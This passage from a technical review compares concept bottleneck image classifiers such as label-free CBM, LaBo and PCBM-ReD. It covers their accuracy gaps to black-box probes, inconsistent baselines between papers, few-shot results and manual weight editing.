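| LM4CV | 98.34% |

VLG-CBM's result is close to guaranteed because it already had only about five nonzero weights per class. The other three models had no such limit. Label-free CBM's final layer is sparse, but using only the five main concepts would still have changed the predicted species for half of the images.

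The test is slightly harsher than one based on the explanations that users see, because it keeps the same five concepts for every image of a class. An explanation usually lists the concepts that contributed most for one image, which can include a concept with a modest weight but a very high score.

Wong and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary ImageNet networks, keeping only the ten most important features for each class. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5% with a dense final layer, but only from 72.2% to 69.8% with a sparse one. When they instead removed those ten features, accuracy was still 55.2% with the dense layer, so other features could largely replace them, but it fell to 10.8% with the sparse layer.

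They then tested whether people could predict what the models would do. Workers saw five features that a model used for an unnamed class, each shown as a computer-generated picture with its weight, and predicted which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

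In the label-free CBM study, people found the explanations equally reasonable whether or not the final layer was sparse. Asking people to predict the model's behaviour from an explanation is a stricter test, because the listed concepts must largely determine the model's output.

### Editing the weights by hand

A sparse final layer is also easier to repair. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected their ImageNet model in three steps:

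1. Find a misclassified image with a clear label and concept scores that look right, so that the fault must lie in the final layer's weights.
2. Choose a concept that has a high score on this image, matters for the correct class but not for the predicted one, and is unlikely to affect many other images.
3. Raise the concept's weight for the correct class by Δw and lower its weight for the predicted class by the same amount.

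If the wrong class leads by Δa and the correct class should win by a margin b, the required change is

Δw = (Δa + b) / (2 s_j)

where s_j is the image's score for the chosen concept. For a lead of 0.6, a margin of 0.4 and a score of 2.5, Δw is 1.0/5 = 0.2. The correct class then gains 0.5 points and the wrong one loses 0.5, which turns the lead of 0.6 into a deficit of 0.4.

In one case, the model misclassified a hamper as a shopping basket. Hampers are more often woven, so Oikarinen and colleagues changed the weights of the concept "made of rope or string". In another, they used the concept "a green color" to change the model's prediction from cricket to grasshopper.

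Five such edits changed ten weights and raised validation accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. They corrected 38 predictions and introduced 17 new errors. The edits affected ten classes with a total of 500 validation images, so accuracy on those classes rose by 4.2 percentage points. These were the edits that helped on the validation images, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

Editing in this way can't fix a prediction when the concept scores are wrong. Someone can overwrite a wrong score for one image, but the model can make the same mistake on the next. Wong and colleagues found that setting a single feature to zero would have corrected more than 30% of their sparse ImageNet model's errors. Workers agreed that the main feature behind the wrong prediction was visible in about 70% of the misclassified images they were shown.

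## Accuracy with full training data

Papers on label-free and post-hoc concept bottleneck models report ImageNet accuracies from 72% to over 84%. Much of this range comes from differences between backbones. Label-free CBM reached 71.95% on a ResNet-50 that gets 76.13% without a bottleneck. LaBo reached 83.97% on CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, where a linear probe gets 83.90%. The accuracy gap between a bottleneck model and a black box on the same backbone is therefore a better measure of the model's design than its accuracy alone.

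### Reported accuracy and the gap to a black box

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on all the training data, and the gap in percentage points. RN50 is the version of CLIP built on ResNet-50. "ResNet-50" alone means a network trained on ImageNet's labels. CBM-Suite is the framework of Tapli and colleagues, and Flexible CBM is the sparsemax model of Du and colleagues. A dash marks a missing value.

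| Dataset | Design | Backbone | Concepts | Final layer | Accuracy | Black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Post-hoc CBM, text vectors | CLIP RN50 | 206 | Sparse | 83.3 | 88.8 | −5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-free CBM | CLIP RN50 | 128 | Sparse | 86.4 | 88.8 | −2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LaBo | CLIP RN50 | 500 | Dense | 87.9 | 88.8 | −0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Post-hoc CBM, image vectors | CLIP RN50 | 170 | Sparse | 52.0 | 70.1 | −18.1 |
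| CIFAR-100 | Post-hoc CBM, text vectors | CLIP RN50 | 527 | Sparse | 60.0 | 70.1 | −10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Label-free CBM | CLIP RN50 | 824 | Sparse | 65.1 | 70.1 | −5.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | VLG-CBM (2024) | CLIP RN50 | – | Sparse | 66.5 | 70.1 | −3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LaBo | CLIP RN50 | 5,000 | Dense | 69.1 | 70.1 | −1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | PCBM-ReD (2026) | CLIP RN50 | – | Dense | 70.0 | 70.1 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CBM-Suite (2026) | Perception Encoder | – | Elastic net | 92.5 | – | – |
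| CUB | Post-hoc CBM | ResNet-18 | up to 312 | Sparse | 58.8 | 61.2 | −2.4 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | ResNet-18 | 211 | Sparse | 74.3 | 76.7 | −2.4 |
| CUB | LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 10,000 | Dense | 81.9 | 84.5 | −2.6 |
| CUB | PCBM-ReD (2026) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | – | Dense | 84.8 | 84.5 | +0.3 |
| CUB | CBM-Suite (2026) | ResNet-18 | – | Elastic net | 86.7 | – | – |
| Places365 | Label-free CBM | ResNet-50 | 2,202 | Sparse | 43.7 | 48.6 | −4.9 |
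| Places365 | CBM-Suite (2026) | ResNet-50 | – | Elastic net | 35.4 | 47.3 | −11.9 |
| Places365 | CBM-Suite (2026) | Perception Encoder | – | Elastic net | 54.6 | – | – |
| ImageNet | Label-free CBM | ResNet-50 | 4,505 | Sparse | 72.0 | 76.1 | −4.2 |
| ImageNet | Label-free CBM, rerun by Du and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | – | Sparse | 79.7 | 84.1 | −4.4 |
| ImageNet | Flexible CBM (2025) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | – | Sparse | 80.6 | 84.1 | −3.5 |
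| ImageNet | Sammani and colleagues (2026) | ResNet-50 | – | Dense | 73.9 | 76.1 | −2.2 |
| ImageNet | LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50,000 | Dense | 84.0 | 83.9 | +0.1 |
| ImageNet | PCBM-ReD (2026) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | – | Dense | 84.5 | 83.9 | +0.6 |
| ImageNet | CBM-Suite (2026) | Perception Encoder | – | Elastic net | 81.6 | – | – |
| Average of 11 datasets | LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50 per class | Dense | 85.7 | 87.4 | −1.7 |
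| Average of 11 datasets | PCBM-ReD (2026) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | – | Dense | 87.0 | 87.4 | −0.4 |
| Average of 6 datasets | AnyBottle (2026) | CLIP-DINOiser | 145 | Dense | – | – | −0.4 |

The table leaves out post-hoc CBM's hybrid version, because its residual predictor bypasses the concepts.

Designs with sparse final layers usually score two to five points below the black box, and post-hoc CBM loses more on the CIFAR datasets. Dense designs mostly stay within three points of the black box. This is expected because a dense layer on thousands of concept scores can nearly reproduce a linear probe, whatever the concepts are called.

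In the published figures, LaBo beats label-free CBM on ImageNet by 12 points. When Du and colleagues ran label-free CBM on LaBo's backbone, it reached 79.7%, which reduces the gap to about four points. LaBo also uses all 50,000 concepts for every class, while the label-free model used just under 30 per class, so the remaining gap doesn't show that LaBo has better concepts or concept scores.

Random variation between training runs is too small to explain most of the gaps. Oikarinen and colleagues trained label-free CBM three times on each dataset, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.29 points on CUB and at most 0.12 points on the others.

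### Two baselines for one bird classifier

On CUB, post-hoc CBM and label-free CBM both use a ResNet-18 from the same public collection of trained networks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2% accuracy for the network, but Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.7%. Neither paper explains the difference. The two groups may have downloaded different versions of the network or prepared the images differently.

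On birds, both designs lose 2.4 points relative to their own black box. Label-free CBM drops from 76.7% to 74.3%, and post-hoc CBM drops from 61.2% to 58.8% in the final version of its paper. The label-free CBM paper compares its 74.3% directly with the 59.6% reported in an earlier version of the post-hoc paper, and concludes that label-free CBM does better without using the expert concepts. Because the baselines differ, this comparison provides no evidence that either design is better on birds, although label-free CBM does reach its result without concept labels.

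CBM-Suite uses a third ResNet-18. Its bottleneck model reaches 86.7% on CUB, ten percentage points above the black-box model in the label-free CBM paper. A bottleneck is unlikely to improve a network that much, so CBM-Suite's ResNet-18 is probably stronger.

### Outdated figures for post-hoc CBM

The label-free CBM paper gives post-hoc CBM an accuracy of 43.2% on CIFAR-100, while the final post-hoc paper reports 52.0%. The lower number comes from an earlier version of that paper, whose results differ throughout:

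| Version of the post-hoc CBM paper | CIFAR-10, image vectors | CIFAR-10, text vectors | CIFAR-100, image vectors | CIFAR-100, text vectors | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 70.5% | 84.5% | 43.2% | 56.0% | 59.6% |
| Final | 77.7% | 83.3% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 58.8% |

Later papers continued to use the earlier post-hoc CBM results. Yang and colleagues compare LaBo with the earlier figures of 84.5% and 56.0% and report leads of 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.1 on CIFAR-100. With the final figures, the leads are 4.6 and 9.1 points. Gong and colleagues still printed the earlier figures in 2026. Using the final figures doesn't change the order of the designs on the CIFAR datasets, but it narrows the gap on CIFAR-100 by several points.

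The earlier version also helps explain the claim that post-hoc CBM matches the original model on the ISIC skin lesions, which the final table contradicts. The earlier table reported accuracy, at 82.8% for the bottleneck and 83.0% for the original model. Of the 500 test images, 400 were benign, so a model that always answers "benign" would get 80%, and accuracy could hardly have revealed a loss. The final version reports AUROC, which does show a loss.

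### LaBo and the probe it is compared with

LaBo and its linear probe use the same CLIP image encoder but take features from different points in it. The encoder ends with a projection, a matrix that maps its internal features into the space shared with text. LaBo has to use the embedding after the projection because it compares that embedding with text embeddings. The probe uses the features from before the projection, as is usual for linear probes on CLIP.

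In ViT-L/14, the projection is a linear map from 1,024 dimensions to 768. A linear probe on the features before the projection can therefore reproduce any linear classifier on the features after it, but the reverse is not true. This makes the comparison slightly unfair to LaBo.

PCBM-ReD also uses the embedding after the projection, and on average it comes within 0.41 points of the same probe. The projection therefore probably accounts for no more than about a quarter of LaBo's average gap of 1.66 points. The rest must come from LaBo's concepts, its softmax weights or its training. Yang and colleagues train LaBo with Adam, but they fit the probe with L-BFGS, a standard solver for logistic regression, and search for the best penalty on large weights.

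Yang and colleagues choose LaBo's settings and final checkpoint by accuracy on a development set, then report accuracy on separate test images. They have no such test images for ImageNet, so they report accuracy on the 50,000 development images. They also tuned the probe's penalty on those images, which makes the comparison less one-sided. LaBo's lead of 0.07 points amounts to 35 images and is best treated as a tie.

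### Other mismatches between papers

Tapli and colleagues compare CBM-Suite with LaBo and label-free CBM using figures copied from those two methods' papers. For CUB and CIFAR-100, they copied LaBo's accuracy on the development set (81.0% and 86.8%) instead of the test set (81.9% and 86.0%). These errors matter less than the differences in backbone, since CBM-Suite uses Meta's Perception Encoder, a strong recent image encoder, for three of the four datasets.

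On Places365, CBM-Suite reaches 54.6% with the Perception Encoder, 11 points above label-free CBM's 43.7% with a ResNet-50. But when Tapli and colleagues trained CBM-Suite on a ResNet-50 in another experiment, it reached only 35.4%, eight points below label-free CBM. The two ResNet-50 results are more comparable because the black-box accuracy in the two papers was similar, at 47.3% and 48.6%.

The number of training images can also differ. On CUB, Yang and colleagues trained on 3,994 images after setting aside ten per species for development, while Oikarinen and colleagues had about 5,900 training images.

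Reported accuracy varies even between reruns of the same design on the same encoder. For VLG-CBM on CUB with CLIP's RN50, Gong and colleagues report 66.0%, while Zhao and colleagues report 68.0%. Many papers claim improvements smaller than this 2-point gap. A ranking is more trustworthy when one group runs all the designs on the same backbone, though that group may tune its own design more carefully than the others.

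### Gaps measured against other baselines

Stammer and colleagues' main measure is the gap between each model and a black box trained on the same backbone. This avoids part of the problem and lets them compare AnyBottle with label-free CBM, DN-CBM and other designs that use different backbones. Their black box is a small two-layer neural network, which can learn rules that a linear probe can't. AnyBottle's average gap is therefore not directly comparable with PCBM-ReD's, although both are 0.4 points.

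The measure also has a weakness, because a design looks good if the black box it is compared with is poor. Stammer and colleagues, for example, describe their black box for skin lesions as weak and noisy. A strong backbone that already gets nearly everything right leaves little room for a gap.

For MM-CBM, the design in "Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models", the reference is CLIP itself. This model has no final layer with a fixed list of classes. It has one concept layer for images and another for text, and the text layer turns a class name such as "woodpecker" into scores for the same concepts. To score a class, the model:

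1. sets all negative concept scores to zero;
2. multiplies the image's score for each concept by the class name's score for it;
3. adds up the n largest products and divides by the lengths of the two lists of scores.

A user can add a class to MM-CBM by typing its name. Shi and colleagues report that MM-CBM is on average 3.94 points less accurate than CLIP after training on the target dataset, and 9.84 points less accurate without that training. Because only n products count toward a prediction, the 3.94-point gap includes the accuracy lost by keeping explanations short, unlike LaBo's gap.

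Some newer designs have no obvious black-box counterpart. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concept scores with written descriptions. On most datasets, a frozen vision-language model writes five captions for each image. A filter replaces class names and broader category names with neutral words such as "the object". A language model then scores the classes from each caption, and the class with the highest average score becomes the prediction.

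This classifier never receives an image embedding, so it can't rebuild a linear probe from meaningless scores. But no linear probe differs from it only in lacking the bottleneck. Cagliyan and colleagues call the model's accuracy competitive with that of bottleneck models that use image features. That comparison depends partly on the quality of the captioning model and the text classifier. They also used a larger captioning model for ImageNet than for the other datasets, so the paper's results don't all share a backbone.

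### Four backbones and four scoring models

Tapli and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how the backbone affects accuracy. They paired each of four backbones with each of four image-text models, which supply the concept scores used as training targets. All 16 combinations use ImageNet100 and the same training method, with a ReLU in the concept encoder and distillation from a linear probe.

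The backbones are a ResNet-50, the Perception Encoder, and two self-supervised encoders trained on unlabeled images, DINOv2 and Franca. The scoring models are CLIP and three alternatives. SigLIP uses a different training loss, FLAIR is designed to capture finer image details, and SAIL connects separately trained image and language models.

| Backbone | Linear probe | CLIP | SigLIP | FLAIR | SAIL |
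|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 87.0% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 88.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 93.8% | 93.6% |

Averaged over the scoring models, accuracy rises by 6.9 points from the ResNet-50 backbone to the Perception Encoder. Averaged over the backbones, it rises by 3.7 points from the worst scoring model, SAIL, to the best, SigLIP. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the choice of backbone matters more than the choice of scoring model, which is true for accuracy.

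Unlike accuracy itself, the gap to the linear probe depends more on the scoring model than on the backbone. The average gap is 0.8 points with SigLIP, 1.0 with CLIP, 3.5 with FLAIR and 4.5 with SAIL. Across backbones it varies less, from 1.7 points for the Perception Encoder to 3.3 for the ResNet-50. Developers should therefore start with a better backbone to raise accuracy, and look at the scoring model to reduce the accuracy lost to the bottleneck.

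A smaller gap doesn't mean better concept scores. In the same paper's entropy test, SAIL's scores separated relevant phrases from random strings far more clearly than CLIP's did, but SAIL gives the lowest accuracy on every backbone.

The grid uses ImageNet100, which has only 100 classes, mostly objects and animals. The ResNet-50 had already learned these classes from ImageNet's labels. The scoring models could rank differently on scenes or satellite images.

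### Where the gap stays large

LaBo's eleven datasets allow a cleaner comparison across kinds of images because the encoder stays the same. Gong and colleagues add results for three other designs: their own PCBM-ReD; Res-CBM, a 2024 model that adds concepts step by step to fill gaps in its list; and V2C-CBM, a 2025 model that derives its concepts from images.

The next table lists the datasets in order of LaBo's gap. The second column gives the accuracy of CLIP's zero-shot classifier, and the last four give gaps to the linear probe in percentage points.

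| Dataset | CLIP zero-shot | Linear probe | LaBo | Res-CBM | V2C-CBM | PCBM-ReD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 57.1% | 81.7% | −4.4 | −5.9 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 64.9% | 95.0% | −3.8 | −3.3 | −2.1 | −1.7 |
| CUB (birds) | 62.2% | 84.5% | −2.6 | −5.3 | −1.4 | +0.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 31.8% | 64.0% | −2.6 | −9.4 | −3.3 | −1.1 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 58.2% | 83.2% | −1.8 | −7.5 | −2.1 | −1.8 |
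| CIFAR-100 | 78.3% | 87.5% | −1.4 | −4.5 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Food-101 | 90.9% | 93.2% | −0.7 | −3.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 75.3% | 90.7% | −0.6 | −2.3 | – | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 98.1% | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Flower-102 | 79.5% | 99.5% | −0.1 | −1.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet | 72.9% | 83.9% | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

LaBo falls furthest behind the linear probe on the five datasets where CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is lowest. This supports the idea that LaBo loses the most accuracy where CLIP is poor at matching images with text, because all of its concept scores depend on that matching, while the linear probe doesn't use text.

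The amount of training data is a competing explanation, but it doesn't fit every case. Four of these five datasets have at most 70 training images per class, compared with about 1,280 for ImageNet. However, HAM10000 has over 1,000 training images per class on average and still shows a gap. LaBo loses almost nothing on the flowers with about 40 images per class, although a probe with 99.5% accuracy leaves little room for a gap.

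**Textures.** DTD sorts close-up photographs into classes such as striped or dotted. LaBo's removal of class names from its concepts seems to explain little of its lower accuracy here, even though the names are the best descriptions of these classes. When Yang and colleagues put the names back, using 16 training images per class and a smaller encoder, accuracy rose only from 64.8% to 65.4%, while the probe reached 68.7%.

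PCBM-ReD nearly closes the gap on textures with the same encoder, so the projected embedding contains the information that LaBo fails to use. High accuracy only requires that PCBM-ReD's concepts together rebuild most of the embedding, so it may not have found better words for textures.

**Satellite images.** All four designs lose accuracy on RESISC45, from 1.7 to 3.8 points. LaBo's gap amounts to almost 950 more mistakes on the 25,200 test images, too many to be due to chance. The encoder's internal features contain the information needed, since the linear probe gets 95.0%. Some of that information may be lost in the projection into the space shared with text, which would explain why even PCBM-ReD falls short. A linear probe on the embedding after the projection would test this.

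Gong and colleagues suggest that PCBM-ReD loses accuracy on the skin lesion dataset HAM10000 because general vision-language models can't describe skin tumours in the right terms. LaBo has the same accuracy, 81.39%, without using a model to describe the images, so the descriptions are probably not the whole problem. The test set is also small, and each design's loss amounts to only 18 of its 1,005 images.

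On the scene dataset Places365, label-free CBM's accuracy gap shrinks from 4.9 points to 0.3 when the final layer is dense rather than sparse, so sparsity causes nearly all of the loss. This is the best-supported explanation for any of the accuracy gaps.

This explanation may not apply to CBM-Suite's 11.9-point gap on the same dataset. That model has a ReLU in its concept encoder, learns from SAIL's scores and penalises large weights, and each of these could lower its accuracy. On ImageNet100, the ReLU alone lowered accuracy by about five points when distillation was used, and replacing SAIL with SigLIP raised it by 4.6 points.

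## Accuracy with few training images

LaBo is more accurate than a linear probe when trained on only one or two labelled images per class, but 1.7 points less accurate on average when trained on all the data. Yang and colleagues trained both classifiers on the same eleven datasets with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, drawing the training images at random.

| | 1-shot | 2-shot | 4-shot | 8-shot | 16-shot | Full data |
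|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 51.7% | 65.1% | 72.3% | 77.4% | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| LaBo | 63.4% | 68.1% | 72.1% | 76.2% | 79.1% | 85.7% |
| LaBo's lead | +11.7 | +3.0 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

Yang and colleagues report that LaBo beats the probe by an average of 1.5 points across these six settings, but this advantage comes entirely from the settings with one or two images per class. With four or more, LaBo is 1.4 points behind on average. Even with one image per class, LaBo's advantage is smaller than the probe's gain from a second image, since the probe scores 65.1% with two images and LaBo scores 63.4% with one.

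### Differences between datasets

The next table gives LaBo's lead over the probe in percentage points.

| Dataset | 1-shot | 2-shot | 4-shot | 8-shot | 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +28.6 | +10.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | +23.5 | +8.5 | +1.1 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| Food-101 | +22.7 | +8.7 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| UCF-101 (actions) | +18.2 | +8.8 | +3.9 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| DTD (textures) | +11.9 | +3.6 | +0.4 | −2.6 | −4.5 |
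| ImageNet | +8.8 | +1.7 | −1.9 | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| CUB (birds) | +6.5 | +3.5 | −1.6 | −2.4 | −3.1 |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | +6.1 | −1.6 | −5.1 | −3.6 | −3.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | +4.5 | +2.6 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | +3.5 | −10.2 | +1.4 | +3.8 | −6.0 |
| Flower-102 | −6.0 | −3.6 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 |

On CIFAR-10, LaBo reaches 91.1% accuracy after training on ten images in total, compared with 62.4% for the probe. With 16 training images per class, the probe is more accurate than LaBo on every dataset.

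Flower-102 is the only dataset where the probe is already more accurate with one training image per class, at 88.1% against 82.1%. Yang and colleagues note that much of what GPT-3 wrote about flowers doesn't describe their appearance. The probe's accuracy with one photograph per species is also higher than the 79.5% that CLIP's zero-shot classifier reaches using the species' names, which suggests that CLIP's image embeddings separate flower species better than its text embeddings do.

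The skin lesion results fluctuate because there are only seven classes, so a 2-shot model trains on 14 images. The probe's own accuracy falls from 55.3% at 2 shots to 44.5% at 4. The tables don't report the spread between random draws, so any single result in this row is weak evidence.

### What the language model adds

A linear probe starts with no information about any class, so one photograph of a woodpecker isn't enough to determine whether the red head, the tree trunk or the sky identifies the species. LaBo starts with weights that favour the phrases GPT-3 wrote for each class, so training on the photograph only adjusts an existing classifier.

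Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy without training by giving each class the average CLIP score of its LaBo concepts, which is the rule that LaBo's starting weights define. Accuracy averages 32% across ImageNet and datasets of birds, flowers, food, aircraft and textures. With one training image per class, LaBo averages 59% and the probe 51%. GPT-3's descriptions are therefore a weak classifier by themselves but a useful starting point for training. One likely reason for the jump from 32% to 59% is that CLIP gives some phrases high scores on almost any image, so classes with those phrases are predicted too often until training corrects the weights.

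Yang and colleagues also found that the language model's weights matter most with few training images when they compared them with random starting weights. They show the results of this comparison only as a chart of averages.

Their comparison with CompDL on birds, using the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, suggests how a concept model performs without such starting weights. With one image per species, CompDL, which learns its weights freely, reached 13.6% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for the probe and 35.1% for LaBo. With five images, CompDL reached 33.2%, the probe 55.4% and LaBo 55.7%. CompDL and LaBo also use different concept lists, so the starting weights may not explain the whole gap between them, but a bottleneck alone doesn't make a model good at learning from few images.

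### Probes that know the class names

The probe in these comparisons doesn't use the class names, but CLIP's zero-shot classifier does, through CLIP's text encoder, and it needs neither GPT-3 nor training images. Gong and colleagues ran this classifier with the ViT-L/14 encoder, and it averaged 69.7% on the same eleven datasets, higher than LaBo's accuracy at 1 shot (63.4%) and at 2 shots (68.1%).

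At 1 shot, LaBo is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP only on aircraft, flowers, actions and satellite images. On CIFAR-10, where LaBo's lead over the probe is largest, it reaches 91.1%, while zero-shot CLIP reaches 95.6% using only the ten class names. At 16 shots, LaBo is still slightly less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, both CIFAR datasets and food, and 2.5 points less accurate on skin lesions.

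A few-shot black-box classifier can also use CLIP's text embeddings. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) notes that a probe's weight matrix can start from the text embeddings of the class names, which makes the probe identical to the zero-shot classifier before training. *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training* (2023) also limits how far the weights can move from that start, pulling them back to the limit if a training step takes them past it. This removed the usual drop in ImageNet accuracy between zero-shot and 1-shot classification. With many images per class, starting from the text embeddings no longer made a difference.

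TaskRes is a similar method that adds a learned correction, initially zero, to each class name's text embedding. *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports TaskRes's accuracy with ViT-L/14 on six of LaBo's datasets: ImageNet, aircraft, food, flowers, textures and actions. The table gives averages over these six.

| | 1-shot | 2-shot | 4-shot | 8-shot | 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
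| Linear probe | 53.1% | 64.1% | 71.6% | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| LaBo | 63.1% | 67.8% | 71.8% | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| TaskRes | 71.8% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |

With one training image per class, LaBo is 10 points ahead of the ordinary probe but almost 9 points behind TaskRes. The papers selected their training images separately and may have used different prompts, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

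The exception is the human action dataset, where LaBo is more accurate than TaskRes at every number of shots, for example 84.6% against 80.1% with four images per class. Yang and colleagues wrote separate GPT-3 prompts for this dataset, asking how a person performs the action and what one can see while it happens. The resulting descriptions may give CLIP more information than a class name such as "long jump" does.

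Initializing a classifier from text also doesn't guarantee that training will improve its accuracy. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which used a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, TaskRes with one image per class raised average accuracy from 57.7% to 61.3% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 60.4% to 57.9%.

One can object that LaBo shouldn't have to compete with classifiers that use class names, since it removes them on purpose to keep its explanations informative. Removing them greatly lowers accuracy. CuPL, a zero-shot method, classifies images by comparing them with sentences that a language model wrote about each class. Gong and colleagues measured its accuracy at 73.5% on ImageNet and 91.2% on food with class names in the sentences, and Zhang and colleagues measured 59.2% and 66.3% without them. The comparison with TaskRes therefore mostly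 reflects the effect of leaving out the names, and doesn't show that GPT-3's descriptions are useless. But someone who chooses LaBo over a black box still has to accept this loss of accuracy, which the usual comparison with a linear probe doesn't reveal.

### Labels and prior exposure that the shot count leaves out

LaBo's results also depend on more labelled images than the number of shots suggests, because Yang and colleagues chose its settings using a labelled development set. For birds at 1 shot, they used 200 images for training and 2,000 for development. The linear probe used the same development images, but only to set the strength of its penalty. A user with one labelled image per class couldn't tune either model this way.

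*Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) raises the concern that CLIP's pretraining data may have included the classes in few-shot benchmarks. That would raise LaBo's accuracy too, since LaBo uses CLIP for both its image embeddings and its concept scores. With one training image per class, LaBo could be much less accurate on a subject that is new to CLIP.

Black-box methods have continued to improve. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, retrained all of CLIP's weights on 1 to 16 images per class, which earlier researchers had mostly avoided because they expected the model to overfit. With plain stochastic gradient descent, full fine-tuning beat CoOp (a prompt-learning method) and LP++ (a linear probe that also uses the class names) on average over eleven datasets, at every number of images per class.

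With the Adam optimiser, the same training often ended far below zero-shot accuracy. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. With only a handful of images, this estimate is too small, so the updates are too large. In three tests, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's. LaBo also uses Adam but trains only its final layer, so this result doesn't show that LaBo would do better with SGD.

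### CoOp and prompt tuning

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduced CoOp, which adapts CLIP's zero-shot classifier. CoOp replaces the words before the class name, such as "a photo of a", with vectors that it learns from the training images. Both encoders stay frozen. The learned vectors don't have to correspond to any words, so a person can't read them as an explanation.

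Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with CoOp at 16 shots on five datasets, using the ViT-B/32 encoder.

| | Aircraft | Food | Flowers | Textures | Actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 39.4% | 77.0% | 95.9% | 68.7% | 80.0% | 72.2% |
| CoOp | 33.2% | 78.5% | 95.0% | 65.4% | 78.7% | 70.1% |
| LaBo | 37.3% | 76.0% | 92.4% | 64.8% | 80.1% | 70.1% |

LaBo matches CoOp on average, even though CoOp uses the class names. LaBo averages 70.8% when the names are left in its concepts. However, the ordinary probe beats all of these models, and class names help least at 16 shots. On the six datasets in the TaskRes comparison, with ViT-L/14, CoOp beat LaBo by seven points at 1 shot (averaging 70.3%) and by two points at 16 shots (averaging 80.7%).

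The CoOp paper attributes poor results on food to noisy training images, some of them mislabeled. This could also be why neither LaBo nor the linear probe matches zero-shot CLIP on food, even with 16 images per class.

### Newer bottleneck models

Gong and colleagues report that PCBM-ReD beats LaBo by an average of 5.0 points across the few-shot settings. PCBM-ReD's classifier starts from the text embeddings of the class names. If the average weights all five settings equally, PCBM-ReD reaches about 77% accuracy, compared with 72% for LaBo and 70% for the ordinary probe.

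However, the 1-shot model used far more than one image per class, because Gong and colleagues extracted and selected the concepts using all the training images, though without their labels. PCBM-ReD's concepts also reproduce nearly the whole embedding, so it probably outperforms LaBo because it behaves like a text-initialised probe.

ALBM gives every class its own concepts. With 16 training images per class, it reached 91.9% accuracy on half of the bird species, compared with 86.4% for the linear probe. On half of ImageNet's classes, it reached 75.0%, below both the probe (78.5%) and zero-shot CLIP (77.2%).

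*Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents CoAt-CBM, which learns which parts of an image to use for each concept. Each concept has a trainable query vector, which the model compares with CLIP's features for the whole image and for small patches. The model then averages these features, giving closer matches more weight. The concept score is the cosine similarity between this average and the concept's text embedding. During training, a second loss raises the scores of the concepts written for the image's class relative to all the others.

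On a collection of datasets that partly overlaps with LaBo's, CoAt-CBM averaged 56.5% accuracy at 1 shot, compared with 51.5% for a linear probe. It also led at 8 shots (81.5% against 77.7%) and with full data (90.0% against 86.8%). LaBo's lead disappears with more images, but CoAt-CBM's mostly persists, probably because it has a trainable attention module and uses patch features that the probe doesn't receive. CoAt-CBM uses the language model's knowledge only in the second loss, which may be why its 1-shot gain is smaller than LaBo's.

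The second loss matters much more for the explanations than for accuracy. Removing it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy with full data only from 98.5% to 98.4%, but the share of top-scoring concepts that fitted the image, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 89.6% to 9.9%.

### Explaining predictions without labelled images

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, present EZPC, which explains CLIP's zero-shot classifier with concepts. It gives concept scores to the class names as well as to the image. With t_k for the text embedding of class k's name, the class score is

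z_k(x) = (W_c f(x)) · (W_c t_k)

The score for a class is a sum with one term per concept, and each term is the concept's score for the image multiplied by its score for the class name. If "red head" scores 0.5 for the image and 0.4 for "woodpecker", it adds 0.2 to the woodpecker's score. Two negative scores also give a positive product, so a concept can count towards a class because it fits neither the image nor the name.

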